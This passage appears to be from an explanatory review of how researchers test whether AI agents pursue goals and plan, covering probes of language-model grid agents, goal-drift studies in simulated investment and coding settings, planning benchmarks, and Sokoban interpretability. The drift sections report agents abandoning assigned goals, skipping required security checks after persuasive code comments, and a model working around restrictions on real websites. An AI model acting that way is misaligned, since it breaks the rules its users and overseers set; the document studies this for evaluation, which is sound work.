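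### A key without a door

Arghal and colleagues also tested whether an irrelevant object would distract the agent. In one set of grids, the agent had to fetch a key to get through a locked door and reach the goal, and it succeeded every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The agent still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17% of them, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

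A random step on open ground shortens the distance to a given cell about half the time, so 75% suggests a real attraction. But the 75% figure is based on few moves, because only about 3% of all moves were non-optimal.

In a third set of grids, two routes to the goal were equally short, and one of them passed a useless key. The agent collected the key in 67.3% of runs. This is clearly more than half, but the agent might prefer that route even without a key. Arghal and colleagues do not report how often it takes the same route in an identical grid with no key, which would be the right baseline. The success rate was 71.4% with the key and 75.5% without it. With about 100 runs of each kind, the standard error of this difference is about six percentage points, so the key may not have affected success.

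They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because it has read about games in which keys matter. Another possible explanation is the prompt, which described how keys and doors work and stressed that the agent must pick up the key before it can open the door. An agent that reads this and sees a key may fetch it out of caution. Replacing the key with an object that the prompt does not mention would help separate the two explanations.

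### Mistakes that fit the agent's own map

An agent that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing the goal but representing the grid incorrectly. To investigate this, Arghal and colleagues trained probes, which are small classifiers that predict specific information from a network's internal activity. One probe was given the activity from just before the model began to reason and a cell's coordinates, and was trained to classify the cell as wall, open floor, agent or goal.

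A probe with a hidden layer identified about 70% of cells correctly, compared with at most 39% for a linear probe, which can only add up weighted activity. The information is therefore present, but not in a simple form. The resulting map is imprecise. Arghal and colleagues report that the probe found 87% of goal cells on the largest grids, but only 7% of the cells it labelled as the goal were correct, so it marked about a dozen cells for each real goal cell (0.87/0.07). The cell it rated most probable was on average less than two steps from the true location.

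They then computed the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. The last column of the table shows how many of the agent's real mistakes were correct moves on the decoded map.

| Grid size | Moves optimal on the true grid (%) | Moves optimal on the decoded map (%) | Mistakes that were optimal on the decoded map (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 | 97.3 | 90.1 | 48.3 |
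| 9 × 9 | 95.2 | 88.2 | 42.4 |
| 11 × 11 | 84.1 | 77.3 | 74.2 |
| 13 × 13 | 79.4 | 78.5 | 64.5 |
| 15 × 15 | 78.7 | 78.5 | 60.1 |

On average, 57.9% of the mistakes would have been correct choices if the decoded map had been accurate. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate internal map, not from a lack of goal-directedness.

Some of this agreement must be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four moves usually lead closer to the goal, so up to half of the agent's mistakes would count as correct moves even on an unrelated map. Agreement was well above that level, at 88%, in grids with few inner walls, but only 37% in the densest mazes, where usually only one move is right. Testing the agent's moves against maps with the same number of randomly placed errors would give a proper baseline for chance agreement.

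The table also contains evidence against the conclusion, because the agent's moves fit the true grid slightly better than the decoded map at every size. If the agent acted on the decoded map, the map should predict its moves better than the true grid does. Arghal and colleagues attribute the difference to reducing an uncertain location to a single cell. When they counted a move as correct if it suited any of several likely positions, the decoded maps fitted better than the true grid. But almost any move will suit at least one position if the list is long enough. The probe may also make errors that the agent does not, especially since the agent can reread the text of the grid while it reasons.

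Another probe was trained to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using the model's activity after reasoning, up from 41.5% before. Activity from before reasoning was better for predicting longer sequences, and with it the probe got all of the first five moves right in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would achieve about 0.1%, but guessing common sequences would do better because routes contain many straight stretches. The map probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60% after reasoning. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the layout of the grid towards the next move.

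A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test for this, Arghal and colleagues copied activity from a run with a different goal or agent position into the run under test. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once changed it, but only when the copied activity came from the text of the grid or from just before the answer. Replacing everything the network has computed about the grid is close to giving it a different grid, so this result does not show that the decoded map guides the agent's moves.

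### Keeping to a goal under pressure

Navigating one of these grids takes at most a few dozen moves. Over a longer task, an agent may gradually abandon its goal, which is called goal drift. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests for this with a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, a set of standing instructions at the start of the conversation, gives the agent a goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Every stock offers either low emissions or high profits, so each purchase serves one goal at the expense of the other.

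In some runs, the agent receives emails and news articles that argue for the competing goal without ever instructing it to switch. The drift score is

$$\text{drift}=\max(0,\ \phi_{\text{baseline}}-\phi_{\text{test}})$$

where φ is the share of the available money that the agent puts into stocks that suit its assigned goal. The baseline comes from the same agent without any pressure. If it invests 80% in suitable stocks without pressure and 60% with it, the score is 0.2.

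Arike and colleagues tested four 2024 models, and all of them drifted under pressure. When the prompt only stated the goal of making profits, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had drift scores above 0.9, while two smaller models scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Telling the agents that this was their "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift, especially in the two more capable models. Much of the drift under the weaker prompt may therefore have been a reasonable response to an instruction that did not rule out other considerations.

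In a harder test, the agent pursues profits for up to 64 steps as a means to its main goal, then has to recognise that this phase is over and switch to cutting emissions. Drift generally grew with the length of the first phase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, even after about 90,000 tokens of conversation, but in the most difficult condition it often failed to sell the stocks it held from the first phase.

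Arike and colleagues tested several explanations for the drift. When they replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length, most drift disappeared, so distance from the original instruction was not the main cause. When they erased the conversation but left the agent's investments in place, drift no longer grew with the length of the first phase, so the record of the agent's own earlier actions seems to have been responsible. In another version, they replaced the agent's past replies with meaningless sentences, and drift increased with the number of such replies. This result is ambiguous, because an agent that copies nonsense cannot trade and gets the maximum drift score without pursuing any competing goal.

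An agent can also look steadfast because it copies its own earlier actions. If the right action stays the same, such an agent will keep to its goal under any amount of pressure. It fails only when the right action changes. The direction table in the five-by-five maze similarly works until the square moves, but the agent's habit forms within a single conversation.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the pressure test on newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models showed practically no drift over 30 steps. But the non-reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model Qwen3-235B carried on drifting when they took over from GPT-4o mini, an older model that had already drifted. Reasoning models resisted better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

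In another experiment, the researchers rewrote the system prompt after 15 steps, changing the goal from profits to emissions. GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning consistently kept pursuing profits, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched. The researchers did not announce the change in the conversation, so the models that kept pursuing profits may not have detected it, or may have treated their own history as better evidence of the user's goal than the new prompt.

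The effect of an inherited history also depends on the setting. Menon and colleagues built a second simulation in which the agent decides the order in which a hospital sees emergency patients. Most models recovered from a drifted history there, including some that had not recovered in the trading simulation. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is less likely to cause confusion than managing investments. Some apparent drift is a misunderstanding of the instructions, since GPT-5 mini recovered fully in the trading simulation only when the prompt stated that the agent had to use its whole budget, including the stocks it already held.

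### When trained values oppose the instruction

Arike and colleagues found that pressure worked better when it appealed to helpfulness, harmlessness or honesty, which the models' training encourages. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, tested this by running the same conflict in both directions. A coding agent worked through 12 requests under a standing rule that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security. Before each request, the researchers inserted code comments arguing for the other value.

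When the rule required GPT-5 mini to skip a security check for speed, it complied at first but broke the rule in every run by the ninth request. When the rule required the check and the comments favored speed, it rarely broke the rule. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a similar asymmetry between privacy and data quality, and between security and convenience. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception, as it drifted away from privacy after comments promoting the full data as more useful.

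An agent that breaks the rule may therefore be consistently pursuing another goal, but a score based only on the prompt's goal would count this as failure. The comments also change what a sensible agent should do. The strongest ones claimed that auditors had found a serious violation and that a new policy applied immediately. A human programmer who read this might also stop following the old rule, or ask someone. To separate drift from reasonable updating, an experimenter could compare agents' responses to these comments with their responses to a notice with real authority and to an obviously false one.

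### Planning problems in disguise

Researchers also worry that a model may do well on a familiar task because it remembers solutions. In a planning problem, the model must find a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Researchers can test for memory by replacing the names of all objects and actions with random strings. The problem's logic stays the same, so a conventional planning program performs as before, but a model that relies on familiar words can no longer use them as cues.

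Early language models often failed even without the disguise. In *PlanBench* (2022), a collection of planning tests, GPT-4 failed most of the tests in Blocksworld, a classic puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. That result is now out of date. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new problems, many far larger than PlanBench's, with and without the disguise.

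| System | Ordinary names: problems solved | Random names: problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (conventional planner) | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro failed only 14 of the disguised problems that it had solved undisguised, although it needed much more reasoning. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure and never recognised the other four. It failed seven previously solved problems in each group, out of 104 in the recognised puzzles and 141 in the others. If recognition explained its success, it should have failed more of the puzzles it did not recognise, so memory of particular puzzles cannot explain most of its performance.

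However, solving a disguised puzzle does not show that a model compares plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved every block to the table and then built the required stacks. This method may take more moves than necessary, but it works for any arrangement, so the model can follow it without considering alternatives.

In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) examined plan length as well. In their main Blocksworld tests, each stack contained at most one block that the model needed, so it could dig out the blocks one by one and place them in order. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans even for some problems with more than 100 such blocks. The researchers then put two needed blocks in each stack, which made the order of digging matter. The model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved with a shortest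 plan fell from 21% to 10%, and its valid plans were typically 25–35% longer than necessary.

Bohnet and colleagues infer that the model had learned an efficient strategy for the simpler arrangement and fell back on a cruder one when the first no longer applied. If they had counted only solved problems, they would have seen no change. Plan length can reveal a heuristic that still reaches the goal, but a search that stops at the first workable plan would also produce overly long plans.

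### Revaluation in a prompt

Revaluation tests can also be given in words. The experimenter describes several rooms and their rewards, says that one reward or passage has changed, and asks which way to go. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) used tests of this kind, based on cognitive science, to study planning in eight language models, including GPT-4. The results did not support the idea that the models could plan without special preparation. One proposed explanation was that the models did not understand how the places or items in a problem were connected.

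A rat that keeps pressing the lever has a habit from earlier training. In the verbal version of the test, the language model has usually never acted in the rooms that the prompt describes, so it has no cached values for them. A wrong answer therefore shows that it failed to combine statements in the text, not that it acted from habit. To test for a habit, the experimenter would first have to let the model act in the environment many times, as Arike and colleagues did with their long profit-seeking phase.

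CogEval's models are also three years old, and newer models are better at combining statements. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) gave 11 open models two facts about three people or things, such as who is whose daughter, and asked about a relationship that the facts implied. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, even when random three-letter strings replaced the names. Experiments on the models' internal activity indicated that the models mostly stored the facts separately and combined them only when a question required it, much as a planner does. But these questions involve only two facts and no rewards, so they do not replace a revaluation test.

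### Disruptions in mid-task

In most of these tests, the difficulty is present from the beginning or builds gradually. An agent that works for hours will also meet sudden changes, such as a tool that stops working or a user who changes the request. Everitt and colleagues' falling tower and Menon and colleagues' rewritten system prompt are simple versions of such changes. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) provides a simulated Blocksworld in which agents act through a standard software interface. It lists runtime errors, changing goals and collapsing stacks as future additions.

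A test that changes the environment partway through a task needs a control in which the same change is present from the start. Suppose an agent completes 90% of tasks normally, 40% when a tool breaks halfway through, and 45% when the tool is missing from the beginning. Most of the loss then comes from the missing tool, and the agent copes with the interruption fairly well. If it instead completes 85% of tasks when the tool is missing from the beginning, it can manage without the tool but fails to adapt when the tool breaks. The control run also needs to allow only as many steps as the agent has left when the tool breaks, because otherwise the agent has more time to find another way in the control.

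The experimenter must also decide in advance which detours are acceptable. If a file is missing, the agent recovers well by looking for a copy, but if access to the file is forbidden, it should stop or ask. A score that counts only completed tasks would reward an agent for getting around the restriction. Outside controlled tests, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, in most cases by working around a restriction instead of stopping.

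## Why search and heuristics can pass the same tests

An agent that passes a perturbation test may have compared possible futures, or it may have learned responses that cover the test. The five controllers in the five-by-five maze help to explain why these are hard to tell apart, because the example specifies how each controller chooses its moves. Suppose an experimenter makes one of four changes:

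- Moved goal: the green square goes from the upper right corner to another cell.
- New wall: a wall on the right side of the centre cell closes the eight-step route but leaves the ten-step one open.
- Displaced agent: when the agent reaches the centre, the experimenter carries it to the lower right corner.
- Swapped controls: "right" now moves the agent left and "left" moves it right, but nothing in the agent's observations announces this.

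| Controller | Moved goal | New wall | Displaced agent | Swapped controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: memorised sequence | Fails: walks to the old corner | Fails: wastes a move on the wall and ends up short | Fails: has only four moves left | Fails: never leaves the left edge |
| B: direction table | Fails: walks to the old corner | Fails: pushes against the wall forever | Passes: has a stored move for every cell | Fails: pushes against the left edge forever |
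| C: compass | Passes unless a wall is in the way | Fails: pushes against the wall forever | Passes unless a wall is in the way | Fails: pushes against the left edge forever |
| D: amortized policy | Passes: takes in the square's new position | Passes: takes in the new wall | Passes: has a good move from any cell | Fails: pushes against the left edge forever |
| E: planner | Passes: searches for a route to the new position | Passes: finds the ten-step route | Passes: searches again from the new cell | Fails: plans with the old controls |

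An agent that passes the first three tests cannot be A, B or C, unless it reached a moved square by luck. But D and E both pass, and will keep passing as long as the mazes resemble the ones D trained on.

Swapping the controls does not distinguish search from heuristics either. The planner fails because its model of the controls is out of date, so failing a test does not rule out search, as KataGo's losses and MuZero's failure to adapt also showed.

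### A table that copies the planner

For any planner and any finite set of tests, some program without search gets exactly the same results. The program can look up each move in a table, made by running the planner through the tests and recording each move alongside everything the planner had observed before making it. If chance plays a part, the table needs an entry for each way the tests could unfold, but it is still finite if the tests have time limits and finitely many possible observations. The essay *ruling out lookup tables* makes the more general point that a table can reproduce any finite record of a program's inputs and outputs.

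Training is unlikely to produce exactly this table, but it can produce simpler substitutes for search. The essay *towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* gives the example of mazes without loops, where the rule "stay against the left wall" solves every maze a tester could try. Akam and colleagues' fixed rules, which imitated planning in the two-step task, are another example.

The essay discusses when agent-like behaviour implies an agent-like structure, meaning roughly a model of the world, a planning module and a representation of what the agent values. It contains no theorem or precise conjecture. For now, a test result can only make it more or less probable that an agent uses search, and how much depends on how often agents without search would get the same result.

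### What a pass is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference between tests can be. Before any tests, a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that an agent searches, which is odds of 1 to 9. The tester then runs five tests. An agent that searches passes each of them with probability 95%, an agent that does not search passes each with probability 85%, and the results are independent. If the agent passes all five, Bayes' rule gives

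$$\text{odds}=\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\left(\frac{0.95}{0.85}\right)^5\approx 0.19,\qquad P(\text{search})=\frac{0.19}{1.19}\approx 16\%$$

Suppose the tester had instead run a single test that agents with search pass 80% of the time and agents without it 10% of the time. After a pass,

$$\text{odds}=\frac{0.10}{0.90}\times\frac{0.80}{0.10}\approx 0.89,\qquad P(\text{search})=\frac{0.89}{1.89}\approx 47\%$$

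Passing the harder test is stronger evidence of search than passing all five easier tests, although an agent that searches is more likely to fail it than any one of the easier tests. An agent would have to pass 19 easier tests to provide as much evidence. If it failed the harder test, the probability of search would drop to about 2% rather than zero, because agents that search fail that test one time in five.

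The five easy tests would be even weaker evidence of search if they were not independent. Five mazes that differ only in the goal's location probably test the same ability. If any agent that passes one is certain to pass the rest, five passes provide no more evidence than one, and the probability that the agent uses search rises only from 10% to 11%.

The hardest number to estimate is how often an agent without search would pass, because it depends on every heuristic that training might have produced. A tester can estimate it roughly by running the same test on agents whose design rules out search. If some of them pass, passing is weak evidence of search. Even if they all fail, a heuristic trained on more varied situations might have passed, as Witty and colleagues' results suggest.

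### Making a test more telling

Unfamiliar situations are useful tests because stored responses tend to cover only what training covered. *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs* (2026) proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contains sufficiently similar tasks. If so, a task's rarity should predict a model's failures better than it predicts a person's. Chess with slightly altered rules would be a good test, since it is about as hard as chess but much rarer. The proposal is a theory rather than an experimental finding, and its predictions depend heavily on what counts as similar. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved nearly as many planning puzzles with random names as with ordinary ones, so similar wording, at least, is not necessary.

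However, an agent that searches can also fail in an unfamiliar situation if its model is wrong there. A better test arranges familiar parts in a new way, so that the agent's model is still accurate but few of its stored answers fit. In the five-by-five maze, the test could use a new layout of ordinary walls.

Combining changes makes it harder to succeed with stored answers because the number of cases multiplies. *GAZP vs. GLUT*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, points out that a multiplication table for the numbers 1 to 100 needs 10,000 entries. The five-by-five maze has 40 places for a wall between neighbouring cells, and each can be open or closed, so there are 2⁴⁰ possible layouts, or about 1.1 trillion. The agent and the square can be in 600 pairs of cells (25 × 24), so a table that covered every case would need about 660 trillion entries.

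The changes also have to interact. The compass handles a moved goal and a displaced agent together as easily as either one alone, because it needs only the direction and distance from the agent to the goal. A moved goal and a new wall are harder to handle together, because whether the wall is in the way depends on where the goal is.

If the tester knows how much an agent can store, these numbers can rule out a table. *ruling out lookup tables* calculates the smallest possible size of a table that stores every input with its output. If all m entries are different, the table takes up at least

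$$m\log_2 m\ \text{bits}$$

A program of one million bits can therefore hold at most about 63,000 entries, or 31,500 pairs of inputs and outputs. If it answers more than 31,500 different questions correctly, it cannot be looking up every answer.

A similar calculation works for the maze, where the agent chooses among four moves. A table that stored only the moves, at two bits each, would take up about 165 terabytes. A neural network with a million 32-bit weights holds 32 million bits, enough for at most 16 million moves. If such a network solves new mazes drawn at random from the full set, it cannot have memorised them one by one.

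Limited memory does not rule out short heuristics, though. The left-wall rule needs only a few lines of code and solves an unlimited number of loop-free mazes. The tester needs mazes with loops to detect it, because an agent in such a maze can follow a wall forever without reaching the goal.

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* suggests combining these requirements, so that a policy would have to perform well in a wide range of environments, over long runs, with a limit on the length of its description. The hope is that policies that meet increasingly strict requirements will have more and more of an agent's structure. The essay acknowledges that this may be false and that some policies may perform perfectly without any such structure.

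### Finding the goal by choosing environments

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) considers an observer who knows how the environment works and wants to find out which reward an agent is pursuing. In a single environment, many different rewards fit the same behaviour. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because doubling every reward or adding the same amount to each never changes which policy is best. The observer can remove the rest by watching the agent in other environments.

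In one example, an agent always takes a shortest path to cell x in a grid with walls. It may care only about x, or it may also get a smaller reward at y and go through y whenever that takes no extra steps. After moving the walls, the observer can tell from the agent's new routes that y is rewarding too. From another layout, the observer can tell that the agent prefers y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

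Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can set the transitions freely needs surprisingly few environments. The procedure has two stages:

1. The observer pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair. Its choice shows which of the two is at least as rewarding. Each round halves the number of candidates for the best state, and similar rounds find the worst.
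2. In each of the other states, the agent can stay or take a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The observer adjusts the odds of the gamble until the agent is close to indifferent. Those odds place the state's reward on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

One environment can include a choice for every state, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. With 100 states and an accuracy of 0.01, about 21 environments are enough: seven to find the best state, seven to find the worst and seven to adjust the gambles.

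An observer usually has less freedom. Amin and Singh also simulated an observer who could only build walls in a 10-by-10 grid, where the highest reward was 10. With a single maze, the largest error in any cell's reward averaged more than 5, even for the best method they tried. They developed a method that chooses each new maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.

These results support the practice of moving goals and walls to find out what an agent is pursuing. But they assume that the agent behaves optimally for the same reward in every environment, which is often what a perturbation test is meant to check. Once the coin moved, the CoinRun agent did not behave optimally for any reward based on coins. The results also don't identify a mechanism, because the observer would infer the same reward from an amortized policy as from a planner if both behaved optimally.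 And the observer can't rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, because any behaviour is optimal when the reward never varies.

### Two models behind the same behaviour

In the main results behind Bellot and colleagues' bounds on prediction, the agent's model of the world correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment, and the agent chooses whichever decision the model rates best.

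Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for a disease that also depends on blood pressure. In training, treatment 0 works for 40% of patients and treatment 1 for 60%, so the AI chooses treatment 1. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues construct two models that fit the training data perfectly but disagree about these patients:

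| | Treatment 0 works | Treatment 1 works | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, both models | 40% | 60% | Treatment 1 |
| Blood pressure fixed, first model | 20% | 80% | Treatment 1 |
| Blood pressure fixed, second model | 80% | 40% | Treatment 0 |

No amount of data from the training environment would show which model the AI has learned, so the observer can't predict its choice. For other changes, the observer can sometimes rule out certain decisions, and Bellot and colleagues derive the exact condition for this. If the AI learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision.

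An observer can predict an agent's behaviour better after seeing it act competently in several environments, because fewer models fit all of its behaviour. This is a mathematical argument for running many different perturbations. If the agent has learned a proxy for the intended goal, the observer may also be able to make some predictions, as long as the observer knows how closely the proxy and the goal are related. Without that knowledge, the observer cannot use the agent's past behaviour to predict its choices in the new environment.

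The result also applies to planners, so even with proof that an agent searches, an observer could not predict its behaviour without knowing the model it searches with. Bellot and colleagues use "world model" to mean a mathematical description that fits an agent's behaviour, and they make no claim about how the agent computes its decisions.

### A map inside the policy

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a stronger result about what an agent must have learned. The agent receives a goal, such as "reach state 3, then state 7", and chooses its actions accordingly. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can observe all of them, and it can get from any state to any other. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1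 − δ times the best possible chance.

An observer can then work out how the environment behaves just by giving the agent different goals and watching its choices. Let P be the true probability that a certain action in one state leads to another state, and P̂ the observer's estimate. Then

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

With P = 0.3, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 100 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most about 0.07. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or can achieve longer goals.

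The observer gets this estimate by offering the agent a choice between two bets. The agent must try the action many times. It wins the first bet if the action leads to the chosen state at most k times, and the second if the action does so more than k times. The agent's first move commits it to one of the bets. A competent agent will usually pick the bet it is more likely to win, so the observer can vary k and see where the agent's choice changes. If the choice changes when k is about 30 out of 100 tries, P must be about 0.3.

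Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, so the theorem did not guarantee a useful estimate. The average error was still low, and it shrank as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

The theorem holds for any architecture and training method, so a sufficiently general agent cannot have learned good responses without learning how its environment works. But it does not show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it in any particular way. Printed driving directions between every pair of towns also encode much of the road map, and a reader could reconstruct it from them, but following the directions involves no comparison of routes. Similarly, an amortized policy that is competent at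 enough goals encodes a world model but does not use it to plan.

The term "world model" can also mislead. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for many things, including video generators and learned simulators. Richens and colleagues use it to mean any sufficiently accurate estimate of the transition probabilities.

The theorem does not cover agents whose goals all concern just the next state, because such an agent can behave optimally without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities. It also does not cover agents that cannot receive new goals, such as the CoinRun player. An agent may also know more than its choices reveal, for example if it has a good model but plans badly.

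*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose randomly and to environments they can only partly observe. An agent cannot avoid learning about its environment by randomising, although randomising makes the observer's estimate less accurate. The paper also shows that a much smaller range of goals is enough for the theorem to hold.

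Richens and colleagues compare their theorem with an earlier one by Richens and Everitt about changes to the environment instead of the goal. An agent that adapts to enough such changes must have learned a causal model, including which variables influence which. Adapting to these changes requires strictly more knowledge than achieving new goals in a fixed environment. Changing the walls or controls can therefore reveal knowledge that moving the goal does not, but it still does not reveal whether the agent searches.

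### Whether goal-directedness is objective

These theorems take the list of possible goals and states as given. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard object that there is no objective way to draw up such a list, and conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

They argue that goals can always be made more specific. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just food. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. These goals would lead to different behavior in some situations, and no test can try every variation. They also argue that a goal need not be fully represented inside the agent. A mouse could reliably find cheese while being aware only that it is looking for something yellow.

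Some of their examples concern the formalism instead. If a black hole replaces the cheese, the mouse ends up inside it whichever way it moves, so whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the tester defines the mouse's influence on the outcome. If two mice compete for the same cheese, the best move for each depends on what the other will do. The tester must also make assumptions about what the mice know and how they reason about each other, and the calculations quickly become intractable.

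Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score measures how well a system fits the tester's model of it, not a property of the system alone. They draw on Dennett's intentional stance, under which several descriptions of the same system can be valid if each predicts well in its own context. They recommend observing how goal-directed behaviour emerges in realistic simulations with several agents.

They also discuss the reply that scores can be useful even if the concept of a goal is elusive. They are open to this, as long as testers state their assumptions and use the scores only where those assumptions are appropriate. The scores that Brown and Young used to predict their maze agents' choices support the reply. These scores applied only to a particular set of objects and mazes, but whether the predictions were correct did not depend on anyone's point of view.

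The objection is stronger against scores that testers report without specifying the outcome, the perturbations and the baseline. Any test can tell some goals apart but not others, so the tester has to decide which distinctions matter for the prediction. Simulations do not avoid this problem, because someone still has to decide what to vary and record.

Whether an agent searches is a separate question from whether it has a goal. Researchers with access to the network can examine the relevant computation directly.

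## Combining perturbations with measurements inside the network

A network's activations and weights are only numbers, so access to them settles nothing until a researcher knows what each hypothesis predicts about them. The amortized policy (D) and the planner (E) from the five-by-five maze passed the same behavioural tests, but they should differ under four kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | If the agent searches | If it uses stored responses |
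|---|---|---|
| Give it extra time before it acts | It chooses better, mostly on problems with long solutions | It chooses the same, because the answer takes one step |
| Read its activations | They contain several candidate plans, including some it later drops | They contain the next action and perhaps facts about the layout |
| Edit a plan in its activations | It carries out the edited plan over many moves | At most its next action changes |
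| Lower the score of one candidate | It switches to another candidate | There is no score to lower |

An agent can show some of these signs of search without searching, so researchers combine several measurements. They have done this most thoroughly with agents that play the puzzle game Sokoban.

### Planning-like behaviour without a planner

In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull boxes, so a single wrong push can trap one against a wall and make the level unsolvable.

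In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained agents on levels with four boxes in a 10-by-10 grid. Their main network, DRC, is recurrent, and its hidden state is laid out like the board, with a separate set of numbers for each square. Before each move, the network runs through its three layers three times, and each pass is called a tick. The network has no built-in planner or simulator of the game, and its training only reinforced moves that led to reward.

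Guez and colleagues looked for three behavioural signs of planning: generalizing to many new situations, learning from little data, and making good use of extra thinking time. They did not define planning by its mechanism, asking whether a definition should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly.

The agent showed the first two signs. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels of ordinary difficulty, compared with 84% for I2A, an agent with a built-in component for simulating the future. It also handled seven boxes with little loss in performance. When it trained on only 10,000 levels, its success rate was 6.5 percentage points lower on new levels than on familiar ones, compared with a gap of 33.5 points for a smaller version of the network. An amortized policy could achieve these results if it generalized well enough, so the third sign is more informative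 about search.

### Extra time to think

Guez and colleagues gave the agent extra time to compute by forcing it to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. It received the same image at each step, so it gained no new information. This raised the success rate by about 5% on levels of medium difficulty. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped hidden state did not improve, so memory alone is not enough to produce the gain.

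Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC agent and found that six extra thinking steps improved its performance by 4.7%. Levels with longer solutions generally needed more thinking steps. Without the extra steps, the agent failed some levels that it could solve with them. In those levels, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early, which could block the rest of the solution.

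The agent also gained computation time on its own by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, even though every step reduced its reward. Most of these circles began within the first five steps of a level. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent to wait for six steps first, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. When they replaced a circle with an equally long wait, the agent followed its original path for at least 30 steps afterward in at least 60% of levels. They also retrained the agent with the option of standing still for a smaller penalty than moving, and it replaced many of its circling steps with waiting. These results suggest that most circles serve to give the agent more time to compute, though some may be accidents.

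Extra time can also help an agent that doesn't compare plans. Flint's program for the square root of two gets closer to the answer with every repetition, but it has only one guess at a time. In the DRC network, each operation moves information only one square across the board, so an agent might improve simply because information about a distant target has reached the box. Taufeeque and colleagues found no correlation between the thinking time a level needed and the number of positions A* had to examine to solve it. This counts against a search like A*, but not against every kind of search.

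### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that to count as planning, an agent must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts.

To look for plans, they trained linear probes, a simpler version of the probes that Arghal and colleagues used on a language model. Each probe received the 32 numbers that one layer stores for one square. Some probes predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square and, if so, in which direction. Others predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter the square.

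These probes did far better than probes that received the visible contents of the square instead of the activations. The comparison is needed because a probe with enough information about the board could learn to work out the solution itself, and its success would reveal nothing about the agent.

When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels the agent first formed an impossible direct route, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues also made walls appear or disappear and found examples where the agent adapted its plan. This is a blocked-route test in which the experimenter can observe the plan as well as the behaviour.

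The plans also improved when the agent had more time. While it was forced to stand still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the probes became steadily better at predicting what it would later do. Early in training, versions of the agent reliably benefited from extra time only once the probes could read their plans well.

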